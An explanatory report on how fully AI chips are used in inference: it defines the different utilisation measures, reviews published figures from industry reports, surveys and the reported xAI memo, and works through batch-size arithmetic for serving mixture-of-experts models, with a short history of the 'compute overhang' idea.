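# Compute overhang and the utilisation of AI chips in inference

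## What does it mean for an AI chip to be idle, and what is a compute overhang?

AI accelerators, or AI chips, are processors designed for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia or AMD; Google makes its own kind, the TPU. Companies use these chips for training and inference. Training produces a model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference runs the finished model to answer a question, write code or operate a computer. How much AI the world can run depends on how many chips exist and how much of each chip's capacity produces useful output. "Compute overhang" is a name for existing hardware that could run far more capable AI than it does now, once software, scheduling or demand changes.

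On 10 September 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT plan because demand for its new model Astra exceeded its capacity, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups*. By OpenAI's own figures, its computing capacity had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025 (the industry measures data centres by the electric power they can draw). Yet people who examine how operators use their chips keep finding waste. In *GPU utilization is a confusing metric*, an analysis for the data-centre standards body Uptime Institute, Smolaks (2025) cites an estimate that GPU servers do useful work 75 to 85% of the time. Even well-optimised training jobs use only 35 to 45% of the chips' arithmetic capacity while they run, and Smolaks expects inference to use a smaller share.

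Both observations can be true at once, partly because one company's unused chips don't serve another company's customers. Much of the rest of the explanation is that "unused" can describe several quite different conditions. These are easier to tell apart after following one request through a chip.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user pastes in a 2,000-token document and asks for a summary, and the model writes one of 300 tokens. A token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, on average a little less than an English word. The model's weights are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory beside the processor.

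The work begins with prefill. The whole document is available from the start, so the chip can process all 2,000 tokens in parallel, and this one pass produces the first token of the summary. During this pass, the chip computes two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, for every token in every layer of the model. It stores them in HBM, in what is called the KV cache, because the model uses them to relate each new token to everything before it.

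The processor then generates the remaining 299 tokens in the decode phase. Each token depends on the one before, so this takes 299 further passes, one after another. In every pass the processor fetches the weights from memory again, reads the KV cache, computes one token and adds that token's key and value to the cache. Without the cache, it would have to redo the calculations for the entire document in each pass. Even with the cache, decode moves a lot of data for very little arithmetic, which is the main reason most of a chip's arithmetic units are idle while it generates text.

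Operators partly address this by batching requests. If sixteen users want answers at the same moment, the chip can fetch the weights once and use them to generate the next token for all sixteen in the same pass. The number of requests that share a pass is the batch size. Larger batches raise throughput, the tokens per second that a chip produces across all users, but they also make each pass take longer, which lowers interactivity, the tokens per second that each user receives. A program called a serving engine handles batching, scheduling and memory. SemiAnalysis' *AI inference*, a glossary entry from the chip research firm, notes that improving one of these dimensions can make another worse.

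A batch of sixteen also needs sixteen requests. Users send requests at different times, and an AI agent that has called a search engine or started a test has to wait for the result before the model can continue. SemiAnalysis' *GPU utilization* lists such waits, gaps between requests, and low numbers of simultaneous users among the reasons why paid-for chips sit idle.

### What "used" can mean

The coarsest measure is the allocation rate, the share of chips that an operator has assigned to a job or a customer. A cloud company that has rented out 90 of its 100 chips has an allocation rate of 90%, whether or not the customers run anything on them.

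Busy time is the share of time a chip spends running any program at all. Common monitoring tools display it under the confusing label "GPU utilisation". Nvidia defines this as the percentage of a short sampling period "during which one or more kernels was executing", according to a user who quotes the definition in the developer-forum thread *GPU utilization*. A kernel is a program that runs on the GPU, and each GPU contains many processing units, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors. *What is SM utilization?*, from the glossary of the cloud company Modal, gives the extreme example of a kernel that uses only one of these units. On an H100, a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip, utilisation would show as 100% even though the kernel uses less than 1% of the units.

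Smolaks describes the same number differently, as the share of processing units that are executing at a given time, which is closer to a finer metric that Modal lists separately. Nvidia's wording supports the coarser reading, as does a guide from CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs. *Measuring MFU and job performance* explains the standard data-centre counter as the fraction of time with at least one kernel running. Smolaks is still right to warn that a chip can show 100% while it only moves data and computes nothing.

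Model FLOP utilisation (MFU), which Google researchers introduced in 2022, compares the arithmetic that the model needs with the arithmetic that the chip could do at its peak:

MFU = (tokens per second × necessary operations per token) ÷ peak operations per second

A simple model needs roughly two operations per weight for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Bandwidth utilisation applies the same idea to memory. It is the number of bytes the chip moves each second divided by the most it could move.

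An invented example shows how far these readings can differ on one chip. The model has 8 billion weights of two bytes each, or 16 gigabytes in all. The chip can do 1,000 trillion operations per second and read 3 terabytes per second from memory. It decodes for a batch of sixteen users and completes 125 passes per second, so each user receives 125 tokens per second and total throughput is 2,000 tokens per second.

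- The monitor shows 100%, because a kernel is always running.
- MFU is 3.2%: 2,000 tokens at 16 billion operations each make 32 trillion operations per second, out of a possible 1,000 trillion.
- Bandwidth utilisation is about 67%: reading 16 gigabytes 125 times a second makes 2 terabytes per second out of 3, leaving the KV cache aside.

These numbers are all correct, but somebody who saw only the MFU might conclude that the chip could produce thirty times as much, when at this batch size the memory would allow at most one and a half times. They would conclude that there was nothing left to gain if they saw only the monitor. Nvidia's design literature has stated that its systems run "at or near peak utilization continuously", which Smolaks calls a half-truth at best. The statement fairly describes busy time on a machine kept supplied with work, but it describes MFU poorly.

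A further measure is useful output delivered on time, which is what customers pay for. An operator can raise throughput by batching so many requests together that every user's text arrives slowly, but tokens that arrive too late to be useful should hardly count as output. For this reason, SemiAnalysis' benchmark InferenceX reports throughput per chip at each level of interactivity (the speed at which a user receives text) instead of a utilisation percentage, so that two systems can be compared at the same speed. Useful output delivered on time is the best of these measures for judging how much AI a set of chips can run, but it is hard to apply to a whole fleet because what counts as on time differs between services.

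### How the losses multiply

A chip must pass through all of these levels to contribute anything, so the rates multiply. In a hypothetical fleet of 100 chips, the operator allocates 90%, the allocated chips are busy 60% of the time, and they reach an MFU of 20% while busy. The fleet therefore delivers 10.8% of its peak compute (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.2).

| Level | Rate | Equivalent chips remaining | Lost at this level |
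|---|---|---|---|
| Installed | | 100 | |
| Allocated to a job or customer | 90% of installed chips | 90 | 10 |
| Running a program | 60% of allocated time | 54 | 36 |
| Doing the model's arithmetic | 20% of peak while busy | 10.8 | 43.2 |

The fleet delivers about 11% of its peak arithmetic. Multiplying the rates is valid only if each one is measured as a share of the level above it. If the 60% busy time were measured over all installed chips, including unrented ones, it would already include the allocation loss, and multiplying by the 90% allocation rate would count that loss twice. Published figures often come without a stated base, so it is risky to combine an allocation rate from one source with an MFU from another.

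By the table's figures, allocating every chip would raise output by a ninth, keeping every allocated chip busy would raise it by two thirds, and bringing MFU to 100% would multiply it by five. Smolaks puts the state of the art in early 2025 at a little over 50% MFU, and no operator can reach 100% because chips have to communicate with each other. In decode, memory may hold MFU far below 100%, as the example of the 8-billion-weight model showed. Operators at 11% of peak therefore cannot recover all of the remaining 89%.

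The levels also affect one another. If an operator installs faster serving software while the number of requests stays the same, MFU rises but busy time falls, because the chips finish sooner and then sit idle for longer. Users get no more tokens than before, though they may get them earlier. The faster software increases AI output only when more requests arrive or the operator gives the freed chips other work.

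### The idea of an overhang

*Hardware overhang* (2018), by the research group AI Impacts, gives the usual definition of an overhang as a situation in which, once somebody has written the software for powerful AI, the owners of existing computers could switch a great many of them to running it at once. If one powerful system existed, there would then probably be many. AI Impacts also describes the opposite case, in which the software comes before cheap hardware and the first powerful systems are expensive and remain rare.

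The idea of a compute overhang assumes that hardware and software advance at separate rates, so unused capability builds up if hardware gets ahead. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated the two separately. He expected hardware to match the human brain between 2004 and about 2024, and guessed that neuroscience might supply the necessary understanding by 2012.

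The term predates Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the book with which it is often associated. Yudkowsky (2008) wrote of a "hardware overhang" in *Hard takeoff*, arguing that computers had advanced so far ahead of AI theory that nobody knew how to use them for thinking. Two years later, Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg turned the idea into a conditional argument, which Sandberg (2010) summarised in *Why early singularities are softer*. If hardware is holding AI back, the first human-level system will need about all the computing power its makers can afford, leaving little for further copies. If software is holding it back, hardware will have kept improving in the meantime, and the makers can run many copies at once, or faster or larger versions. Bostrom's book discusses the same idea in its chapter on how fast a human-level system might improve. The reading-group summary *Superintelligence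 6* describes a project that grows by orders of magnitude simply by buying more hardware.

A reader's comment under that summary objects that if hardware is cheap and helpful, it would be surprising if the project were not already using a lot of it. The objection still holds up. Developers in 2026 do use a lot of hardware, and OpenAI turned away paying customers because it did not have enough. The original picture, in which the world's computers are available while programmers search for the missing insight, fits this situation badly. Any large overhang today has to lie mostly within the AI chips that companies have already bought.

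The LessWrong forum post *Taboo “compute overhang”* reports that researchers use the term in different senses and recommends avoiding it or defining it each time. It favours a definition based on training, in which an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. LessWrong's wiki entry *Computing overhang* ties the term to new algorithms that use existing computing power far more efficiently. For inference, the relevant quantity is the output that installed chips could produce but do not, which can come from three sources.

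### Where extra capacity could come from

Companies use AI chips for training, for ranking videos and advertisements, and for scientific simulation. They could divert some of these chips to running a capable model, and the 2018 definition refers to this kind of diversion. Utilisation figures don't show this reserve, because the chips may already be fully busy. Diverting chips stops the work they were doing, but chips used for a training run become free anyway when the run ends.

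A chip is idle when it has no tenant, or when its tenant is running nothing on it. Using this time doesn't require other work to stop. Better scheduling or more demand can fill some of the idle hours, but operators deliberately keep some chips in reserve for the busiest hour of the day and for breakdowns. Breakdowns are frequent in large clusters. Smolaks cites a training run at Meta on 16,384 GPUs in which a component failed about every three hours.

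**Unused throughput in busy chips.** A chip that runs all day can produce fewer tokens than it could, because its batches are small or its software is poor. SemiAnalysis estimates that a naive deployment often costs several times as much per token as a well-run one on identical hardware. This unused capacity is the kind closest to the wiki's sense of overhang, and better software can make it available without anyone moving or buying a chip.

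These gains multiply, as the losses do. Suppose 60 of a company's 100 chips serve a model and 40 do other work. Diverting those 40 to the model raises capacity by a factor of 1.67. Raising busy time from 60% to 80% adds a factor of 1.33, and software that doubles the output of a busy chip adds a factor of 2. Together, the three changes raise output by a factor of about 4.4, provided that the diverted chips perform like the rest and there is demand for the extra output.

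Chips that have not yet been built, including those designed specially for inference, are future supply rather than part of an overhang, however cheap they turn out to be. OpenAI, for example, has lined up at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, 6 gigawatts of AMD chips and 10 gigawatts of a custom design with Broadcom, according to Osmonbekov, compared with the 1.9 gigawatts it had in 2025. An operator can install better serving software on existing machines in days or weeks, but new chips have to wait for factories, memory, buildings and electricity. New chips can add to an overhang only once they are installed and running below what they could deliver.

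## How heavily are AI chips used, according to the measurements?

Published figures for the use of AI chips range from 5% to 96%. Some come from monitoring software, some from surveys, and the most quoted one from an internal company memo. Many of the people who produced them sell products meant to make better use of chips. The figures measure different things, although journalists have often treated them as if they measured the same thing.

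### Companies that run their own GPUs

The 5% is the average GPU utilisation in Cast AI's *Kubernetes optimization report* (2026). Kubernetes is an open-source system that many companies use to distribute their cloud software over a group of machines, called a cluster. Cast AI measured clusters at the three largest American cloud providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, following their GPUs until April 2026, and found no significant difference between the providers. Ordinary processors averaged 8% and memory 20% in 2025, both lower than the year before. Cast AI gives its sample as tens of thousands of clusters, and TechNewsWorld's *FOMO Driving GPU Overbuying, 95% of Capacity Idle* (2026) gives it as 23,000.

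Cast AI sells software that automatically shrinks and rearranges such clusters, so it profits when companies believe they are wasting money. In the press release from Cast AI (2026), its president, Laurent Gil, states that "95% of GPU capacity is doing nothing". The firm took all its measurements before the customers switched on its automation. This keeps the product's effect out of the data, but the sample consists of companies that had turned to a seller of optimisation and had not yet optimised anything. A company with a well-run cluster has less reason to go to Cast AI.

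It is also unclear what the 5% measures. Cast AI explains the figure by saying that its customers have roughly 20 times as much GPU capacity as their programs use at any given moment. This sounds like the share of time that GPUs are busy, but it would also fit an average of some finer activity counter. Elsewhere in the report, "GPU utilisation" must mean something else. Cast AI describes a cluster of about 100 GPUs with utilisation of around 100% when every program had a GPU to itself. The figure rose to between 200 and 300% after the customer let several programs share each GPU. Since no chip can be busy 300% of the time, the higher figure must be a kind of allocation rate, based on the number of programs assigned to each chip.

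In that example, the customer needed only 25 to 75 GPUs after the change for work that had occupied about 100. Sharing made each chip between 1.3 and 4 times as productive, which is a large gain but far less than 20 times. In another of Cast AI's cases, the e-learning company ALLEN Digital had kept GPUs running around the clock for seven models that received only occasional requests. Putting the models on shared GPUs cut the cost by 30 to 40%. Smaller machines brought the total saving to more than 70%, though that set-up also ran half the load on cheaper capacity that the cloud provider can take back at short notice. The best-used cluster that Cast AI presents has 136 H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory, and sustained 49% utilisation. If that is good practice for this kind of customer, a realistic ceiling is perhaps ten times the average.

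An average across clusters can also misrepresent how heavily chips are used. If Cast AI gave every cluster the same weight, a test cluster with one GPU counted as much as the cluster with 136. The report also covers hardware from the H200 down to the T4, an old low-end chip, and an idle hour on a T4 wastes far less computing than an idle hour on an H200.

Other sellers describe the same pattern. Debo Ray, founder of cloud infrastructure company DevZero, told TechNewsWorld about clusters with 96 allocated GPUs running at 23%, in which 31 copies of a program did nothing for 22 hours a day. He said teams wait for GPUs to run experiments while their company has idle ones they don't know about. At an Amazon conference in December 2026, Gilad Elyashar of ScaleOps, which also sells resource-management software, said that paid-for capacity was sitting idle during a shortage (Stevens, 2026, *Poor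 resource utilization leaves AI capacity idle amid shortages*). These anecdotes come from people with a product to sell and are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

The technology news outlet VentureBeat has no such product, and its surveys point in the same direction. VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) covers 102 respondents in September 2026, all of whom work at organisations with at least 100 employees or consult for them. Among those whose organisations run AI in production, 81% said the GPUs they use are idle at least half the time. 机器之心's *意外！79%企业GPU利用率竟不足一半* (2026), a Chinese article, combines the July, August and September rounds. It reports 385 respondents, an overall share of 79%, and monthly shares between 77% and 81%. In a random sample of 102 people, chance alone could move such a result by about eight points in either direction, so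 the differences between the months are not evidence of a change.

The 79% is a share of respondents, not of chips or hours. If four fifths of companies keep their GPUs busy at most half the time and the other fifth more than half, the average company's busy time could be anywhere between 10% and 60%. Cast AI's 5% falls just below that range. Its sample of unoptimised clusters or optimism among the survey's respondents may explain the difference. Smolaks notes that many AI teams don't know their actual GPU utilisation and tend to overestimate it. Some of VentureBeat's respondents also lacked detailed knowledge of their companies' systems, as 27% of those who answered did not know, or could not say with confidence, which of their models were open-weight (models whose weights anyone can download).

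According to both sources, a typical company with its own GPUs leaves them unused for much of the time. The same companies' use of AI can still be growing rapidly, because much of it runs on other companies' chips. According to 机器之心, 70% of the companies whose GPUs were idle at least half the time planned to add, expand or replace an AI computing platform within a year. Of those planning a purchase, 90% were considering public clouds and providers of hosted models, and only 8% were considering a cluster of their own. Their employees want the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which a company cannot install on its own GPUs. Some of the idle capacity may also be a deliberate reserve for busy periods, according to the article.

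### Estimates for whole servers and whole sites

The older estimate that GPU servers do useful work 75 to 85% of the time comes from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, an American government laboratory that forecasts the electricity use of data centres. Smolaks reported it in May 2025. The estimate covers whole servers, which usually hold several GPUs, and divides their time into useful work and waiting. A waiting server still draws about 20% of its rated power. Smolaks gives an average of 80% for servers used in training.

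This is an estimate for forecasting, and it fits reasonably well with the laboratory's other numbers. The laboratory expects GPU servers to average 60 to 80% of their rated power between 2024 and 2028. Servers that work 80% of the time would reach that average if they drew 70 to 95% of their rated power while working. The top of this range is probably too high, since Smolaks also notes that even heavy computation rarely makes a server draw close to its rated maximum.

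Cawley (2026), in *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed*, reported Nvidia's claim that as little as 60% of the power in AI data centres goes into AI work, and that failures and restarts take another 10%. This is far from the near-peak continuous operation that Nvidia's design literature had promised. Nvidia also sells a remedy, a method of managing a site's power that is meant to get more computing out of a fixed supply, which it promoted at the 2026 Hot Chips conference (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia touts benefits of its DSX MaxLPS site power management approach*, 2026).

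The 60% figure measures the share of power that goes to AI work, which can differ from the share of chips in use. Data centres also spend electricity on cooling and on converting the supply to the voltage that servers need, so a site could keep every chip busy and still put well under 100% of its power into AI work. Idle chips also draw power. And 60% is the bottom of a range, as the words "as little as" indicate. The figure therefore does not imply that 40% of AI chips are idle.

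### The claim about xAI

The widely repeated claim that the leading AI developers waste nine tenths of their chips goes back to a memo from one developer, Elon Musk's company xAI. Its president, Michael Nicolls, sent the memo to staff in April 2026. Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO* quotes the memo, in which Nicolls called the training performance of the company's computing "embarrassingly low" and promised a significant improvement within two months.

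The Information later reported that xAI's MFU had been around 11% in recent weeks, citing a person who had seen the data in an internal memo. MFU is a share of peak arithmetic, and Nicolls's wording indicates that this one concerns training. The figure comes from one anonymous person, but xAI's president had independently described the performance as poor.

Some reports give lower figures for xAI. In June 2026 the hosts of Latent Space's podcast *The Professor of Outputmaxxing* wrote in their introduction that xAI "could be running at sub-10% MFU". According to gentic.news, SemiAnalysis said that xAI got less than 10% with its earlier training software, which used Google's JAX library, and has since replaced that software with its own framework. These reports may all come from the same internal measurements, so they should not count as three separate confirmations.

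As the story spread, the headline of Mujtaba's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* presented a share of peak arithmetic as a share of chips. All 550,000 GPUs could have been running day and night at an MFU of 11%. A Chinese article, 虎嗅网's *都在说缺算力，90%的AI芯片却被“浪费”了？* (2026), moved from the podcast's remark to the question of whether 90% of AI chips are wasted, and estimated that a $500 million cluster at 10% MFU delivers $50 million worth of computing. By the same method, the best-run training jobs in the industry would also waste about half their money.

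The sensible comparison is with the MFU of other training runs. Smolaks says well-optimised runs reach 35 to 45%, and a researcher at a rival of xAI told The Information that most competitors struggle to exceed 40%. For older models, Latent Space lists about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-3, 30% for Nvidia and Microsoft's Megatron-Turing, 32% for Google's Gopher and 46% for Google's PaLM. The podcast's guest, Anjney Midha, who runs a company called AMP that pools computing capacity for AI developers, puts the best current results at 60 to 70%. That is well above the "over 50%" that Smolaks called state of the art in early 2025.

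Mujtaba contrasts xAI with 43% for Meta's fleet and 46% for Google's, but both figures probably come from single training runs. The 46% matches PaLM, which Google trained in 2022, and the 43% matches the top of the range that Meta published for training Llama 3.1. A well-prepared run on one cluster should achieve higher utilisation than the average across everything a company trains, including failed experiments.

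It is also unclear whether xAI counted only the hours in which training jobs were running, though its result was poor either way. The Information attributes low utilisation partly to research teams using many GPUs at once, then stopping to study the results and decide what to do next. These pauses lower the MFU only if the calculation includes idle hours. If it does not, xAI got between a quarter and a third of the arithmetic per chip that a well-optimised job gets. If it does, the comparison should count idle hours for well-optimised servers too. Servers that work 80% of the time at an MFU of 35 to 45% deliver 28 to 36% of their peak overall, and xAI would have got roughly a third of that.

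At 11% utilisation, 500,000 GPUs would do as much training as about 137,000 at 40%. This assumes that xAI used its whole fleet for training, which it did not. Tom's Hardware reports that Colossus 1, an xAI cluster with more than 220,000 accelerators, went to its competitor Anthropic for inference, possibly because xAI had more capacity than users of its chatbot Grok needed. If so, the cluster was ordinary spare capacity that a company with more customers took over.

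None of this shows how efficiently xAI or anyone else serves a finished model. The Information considers uneven use less of a problem in inference, because developers can run finished models more predictably. Smolaks takes the opposite view, because the number and complexity of users' requests keep changing. They may both be partly right, since a popular service can keep its chips occupied for most of the day and still use little of their arithmetic capacity.

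### Why 5% and 80% can both be right

The main figures, arranged by what they measure, are these:

| Measure | Whose chips | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation rate | Google's internal clusters | 95–96% | Midha on Latent Space; sells pooled computing |
| Time in useful work, whole servers | GPU servers in general | 75–85% | Lawrence Berkeley estimate, reported by Smolaks |
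| GPU utilisation, probably busy time | Cloud customers with Kubernetes clusters | 5% on average, 49% in the best cluster shown | Cast AI; sells optimisation |
| Respondents with GPUs idle at least half the time | Organisations with 100 or more employees | 77–81% | Surveys by VentureBeat; self-reported |
| Share of site power that goes into AI work | AI data centres | As little as 60% | Nvidia, reported by Cawley; sells chips and power management |
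| MFU in training | Well-optimised jobs | 35–45% | Smolaks |
| MFU in training | xAI | About 11% | Anonymous source of The Information |

The allocation rate in the first row is second-hand. Midha's co-founder built the scheduling system at Google, and Midha says that 95% allocation counted as an outage there and that 96% should be standard. Most single-tenant clusters don't reach this level, according to Midha. The allocation rate is only an upper limit on the share of time that chips are busy.

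Cast AI's 5% and Lawrence Berkeley's 80% differ because they describe different owners. Most companies that own GPUs have few of them, while a small number have a great many. Suppose a thousand companies each had 10 GPUs that were busy 5% of the time, and one large developer had 90,000 that were busy 80% of the time. A survey would find idle chips at practically every company, and the average owner's GPUs would be busy about 5% of the time, but the average GPU would be busy 72.5% of the time.

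The workloads also differ. A training job can occupy every GPU in a cluster for weeks, while a company's internal chatbot may receive a few questions an hour and none at night. Cast AI found large swings in use within the day and between weekdays and weekends, which suggests that its customers had bought enough GPUs for their busiest hours. That makes it harder to explain the result of a 2024 Fujitsu report, quoted by 虎嗅网, that more than 75% of companies used less than 70% of their GPU capacity even at peak load.

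Differences in what is measured may also explain some of the gap. A server with eight GPUs could count as doing useful work while only two of them run a program. Monitoring software that reads each GPU separately would record 25% utilisation at the same moment.

If the world's AI chips were busy 5% of the time, filling the idle hours would multiply their output by 20, with no new hardware or better software. At 80%, it would add only a quarter. The 5% figure cannot be applied to all chips, because Cast AI's sample contains only customers of three public clouds who had not yet optimised their clusters. It does not cover the fleets on which the large developers train and serve their models. Alvin Nguyen, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told TechNewsWorld that companies other than large cloud operators, specialised GPU clouds and AI start-ups are unlikely to have enough uses to justify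 buying more GPUs than they need. Those three groups are the ones whose chips matter most for the total.

VentureBeat's percentages cannot be generalised either, because they count companies regardless of how many GPUs each has. The xAI figure describes training at one company over a few weeks, when its own president thought something had gone wrong. The Lawrence Berkeley range has the widest scope and is probably the most accurate for large training fleets, but it is an estimate made before demand grew in 2026. There is no comparable figure for inference at the large developers.

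### What only the large developers can see

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta know how busy their serving fleets are at each hour, how many requests their chips process together, and how many chips they hold in reserve, but outsiders don't. Smolaks writes that many organisations treat this information as proprietary, and that it is hard to collect even inside a company, because the small teams that run AI workloads work far from the people in charge of buildings and equipment. Few operators know what a good level of utilisation would be. Alibaba is a partial exception to this secrecy, since it has published records from its production clusters.

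OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its most expensive plan in September 2026, so it presumably had little spare capacity at its busiest hours. It could still have had many idle chips at night, because those do not help customers who want answers at noon. But a company that is short of capacity has a strong incentive to fill quiet hours with training or other work that can wait. The large developers are therefore unlikely to resemble Cast AI's customers in how heavily they use their chips, although outsiders cannot quantify the difference.

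Electricity use could provide a rough check on utilisation. An idle server draws about a fifth of its rated power. If a working server draws 80%, a fleet that was idle 95% of the time would average about 23% of its rating. Lawrence Berkeley's forecast of 60 to 80% is inconsistent with that much idleness. Smolaks suggests that operators meter the power of a training cluster or a group of inference servers and compare it with their utilisation data.

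Estimating utilisation from electricity use works less well for inference than for training. A GPU that mostly moves data, as in decode, draws a fraction of the power of one that multiplies matrices at full speed. An outsider who saw only the electricity bill could therefore mistake a fleet busy generating text for one that was partly idle.

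## Why does a busy chip use so little of its arithmetic when it generates text?

A current AI chip could do several hundred operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory. Decode needs only a few operations per byte for each user, so most of the arithmetic units are idle.

### How long one step takes

Chips can calculate and read memory at the same time, for example by loading the weights of the next layer while they work on the current one. The time for one step (one pass through the model) is therefore roughly the longer of two times:

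step time = the larger of (operations ÷ peak operations per second) and (bytes moved ÷ peak bytes per second)

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a task performs for each byte moved. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, compare it with the chip's critical value, which is its peak arithmetic rate divided by its memory bandwidth. A task is compute-bound if its intensity is above this value and memory-bound if it is below, which means its speed depends on how fast data arrives.

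The invented chip that served an 8-billion-weight model to sixteen users could perform at most 1,000 trillion operations and read at most 3 terabytes per second, so its critical value was 333 operations per byte. Each weight took up two bytes and needed two operations per user, so the batch of sixteen needed sixteen operations per byte. This limited the chip's MFU to 16/333, or 4.8%. Its actual MFU was 3.2% because it used only 67% of its memory bandwidth.

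More users raise the intensity because they share each reading of the weights. For a model that uses all its weights for every token, Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the batch size at which the two times are equal:

balanced batch = bytes per weight × peak operations per second ÷ (2 × bytes per second)

For the invented chip, this batch size is 333 users. A smaller batch uses more chip time per token and doesn't get text to anyone faster. A larger batch slows everybody down without reducing the chip time per token, so an operator with more than 333 requests at once should start a second copy of the model on other chips.

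Erdil's simple formula leaves out the KV cache. Users cannot share a cache because each one holds a single user's text, and the chip has to read every user's cache in full at each step. By Patel and Singh's figures, the weights of Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each. One user's KV cache takes up 1.3 gigabytes at about 4,000 tokens of text and 43 gigabytes at 128,000. With four users at the longer length, the chip would read more cache than weights in each step. Each additional user adds reading as well as arithmetic, so the part of the model that works on the cache stays memory-bound at any batch size.

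### A trillion-weight model on 72 chips

*Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, works through a realistic case. The model is Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot. It is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only 32 billion of its 1 trillion weights. At 4 bits each, the weights take up 500 gigabytes. The hardware is a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, which together can do 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second (720 PFLOP/s) and read 576 terabytes per second. Each of B users sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000.

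For prefill, Epoch AI counts the operations per token like this:

operations per token = 2 × active weights + 2 × (key length + value length) × context length × heads × layers

The first term is the usual two operations for each active weight. The second is attention, the part of the model that relates a token to all the tokens before it. "Heads" are the parallel units that do this in each layer. Dividing by the rack's speed and multiplying by 8,000 tokens gives about 1 millisecond of arithmetic per user, or about B milliseconds for a batch of B users. The rack also has to read the weights once and write about 280 megabytes of KV cache per user, which takes 0.9 + 0.0005B milliseconds. With 100 users, the arithmetic takes about 100 milliseconds and the memory traffic less than one, so prefill is compute-bound.

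In decode, the rack reads the weights again for every token. Reading 500 gigabytes at 576 terabytes per second takes 0.868 milliseconds, however many users there are. The KV caches add an average of 265 mebibytes per user, or about 0.0005 milliseconds. Over the 1,000 steps of an answer, this comes to:

- memory time = 868 + 0.5B milliseconds
- arithmetic time = 0.3B milliseconds

By these figures, decode alone never becomes compute-bound, because each additional user adds more memory time than arithmetic time.

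| Users in the batch | Arithmetic time (ms) | Memory time (ms) | Share of time the arithmetic units are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 918 | 3% |
| 870 | 261 | 1,303 | 20% |
| 5,000 | 1,500 | 3,368 | 45% |

The share approaches 60% as the batch grows but cannot exceed it. These ideal values assume that the rack always reads memory at its full rated speed.

An operator can also use the idle arithmetic units for the prefill of new requests while decode waits for memory, a technique called chunked prefill. The time for a batch is then the larger of the total arithmetic time and the total memory time:

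batch time = the larger of 1.5B and 869 + 0.5B milliseconds

The two are equal at about 870 users. Adding users raises throughput up to that number, but beyond it throughput stays the same and everyone gets their text more slowly. The rack is compute-bound at 870 users only because it also does prefill, which accounts for two thirds of the arithmetic.

The exact crossover is uncertain because Epoch AI gives the arithmetic time for decode as 0.3B in one place but uses 0.5B in the combined formula. With 0.3B, the crossover would be at about 1,090 users.

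With inputs of 25,000 tokens instead of 8,000, the crossover falls to about 130 users. Attention in prefill compares every input token with all the earlier ones, so its arithmetic grows with the square of the input length, while memory traffic grows only in proportion to it. Long inputs therefore seem to make good use of the arithmetic units if the rack has to process every input token from the beginning. But a coding agent usually sends the same long conversation again with a little added at the end, and the provider can reuse the stored cache for the earlier part. In a price calculation, Epoch AI assumes that 80% of input tokens come from such a cache. Reusing the cache shrinks prefill, but the rack still has to read the whole cache in every decode step. This may be why Epoch AI elsewhere describes long-context software engineering as more deeply memory-bound than short requests.

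### Why mixtures of experts need such large batches

If the rack only had to multiply weights, with no attention or prefill, it would need nearly 10,000 users to balance its arithmetic and its memory. Its critical value is 720 quadrillion operations divided by 576 trillion bytes, or 1,250 operations per byte. A 4-bit weight takes up half a byte and needs two operations per user, so each user adds four operations per byte. A model that used all its weights for every token would therefore balance at about 310 users. Kimi K2.6 uses only about one weight in 31 per token, so each user requires only about a thirty-first of the arithmetic. The rack still has to read practically all the weights, because different users in a large batch need different experts. That raises the balanced batch to about 9,800 users.

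Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX, derives the same rule in a blackboard lecture, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope*. On most GPUs, the balanced batch is about 300 times the ratio of total to active weights. For the models of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, Pope calculates two to three thousand users, assuming that 32 of 256 experts are active. Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, put the number of active experts at eight and estimate about 4,700 users for H100s. Pope's rule gives more than 5,000 users when the ratio is calculated from DeepSeek's 671 billion total and 37 billion active weights. His lower figure seems to result from a mistake about the number of active experts.

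Few small systems can hold batches of this size. Yuan and Long estimate that a server with eight GPUs has enough memory for the KV caches of about 2,200 users with 32,000 tokens each, less than half of what it would need to balance. In production, DeepSeek spreads the experts over 144 GPUs, so that each GPU holds about two experts and receives tokens from thousands of users. According to Yuan and Long, this raises MFU in decode to 20–25%. They give a figure of 2,787 tokens per second per GPU for a 96-GPU cluster, which works out to an MFU of 21%.

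Spreading the experts across chips creates network traffic, because each token has to travel to its experts and back in every layer. In *LatentMoE*, Elango, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), who work mostly on Nvidia's own models, calculated both limits for Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model with 128 experts, eight of them active, on 64 GB200 chips. They found that each expert would need 1,418 tokens per step to become compute-bound, while services that have to respond quickly typically supply a few hundred. Their formula counts one byte per value, but a 4-bit value takes up only half a byte. Using half a byte lowers the threshold to about 430 tokens, so a fast service may be closer to balance than they conclude.

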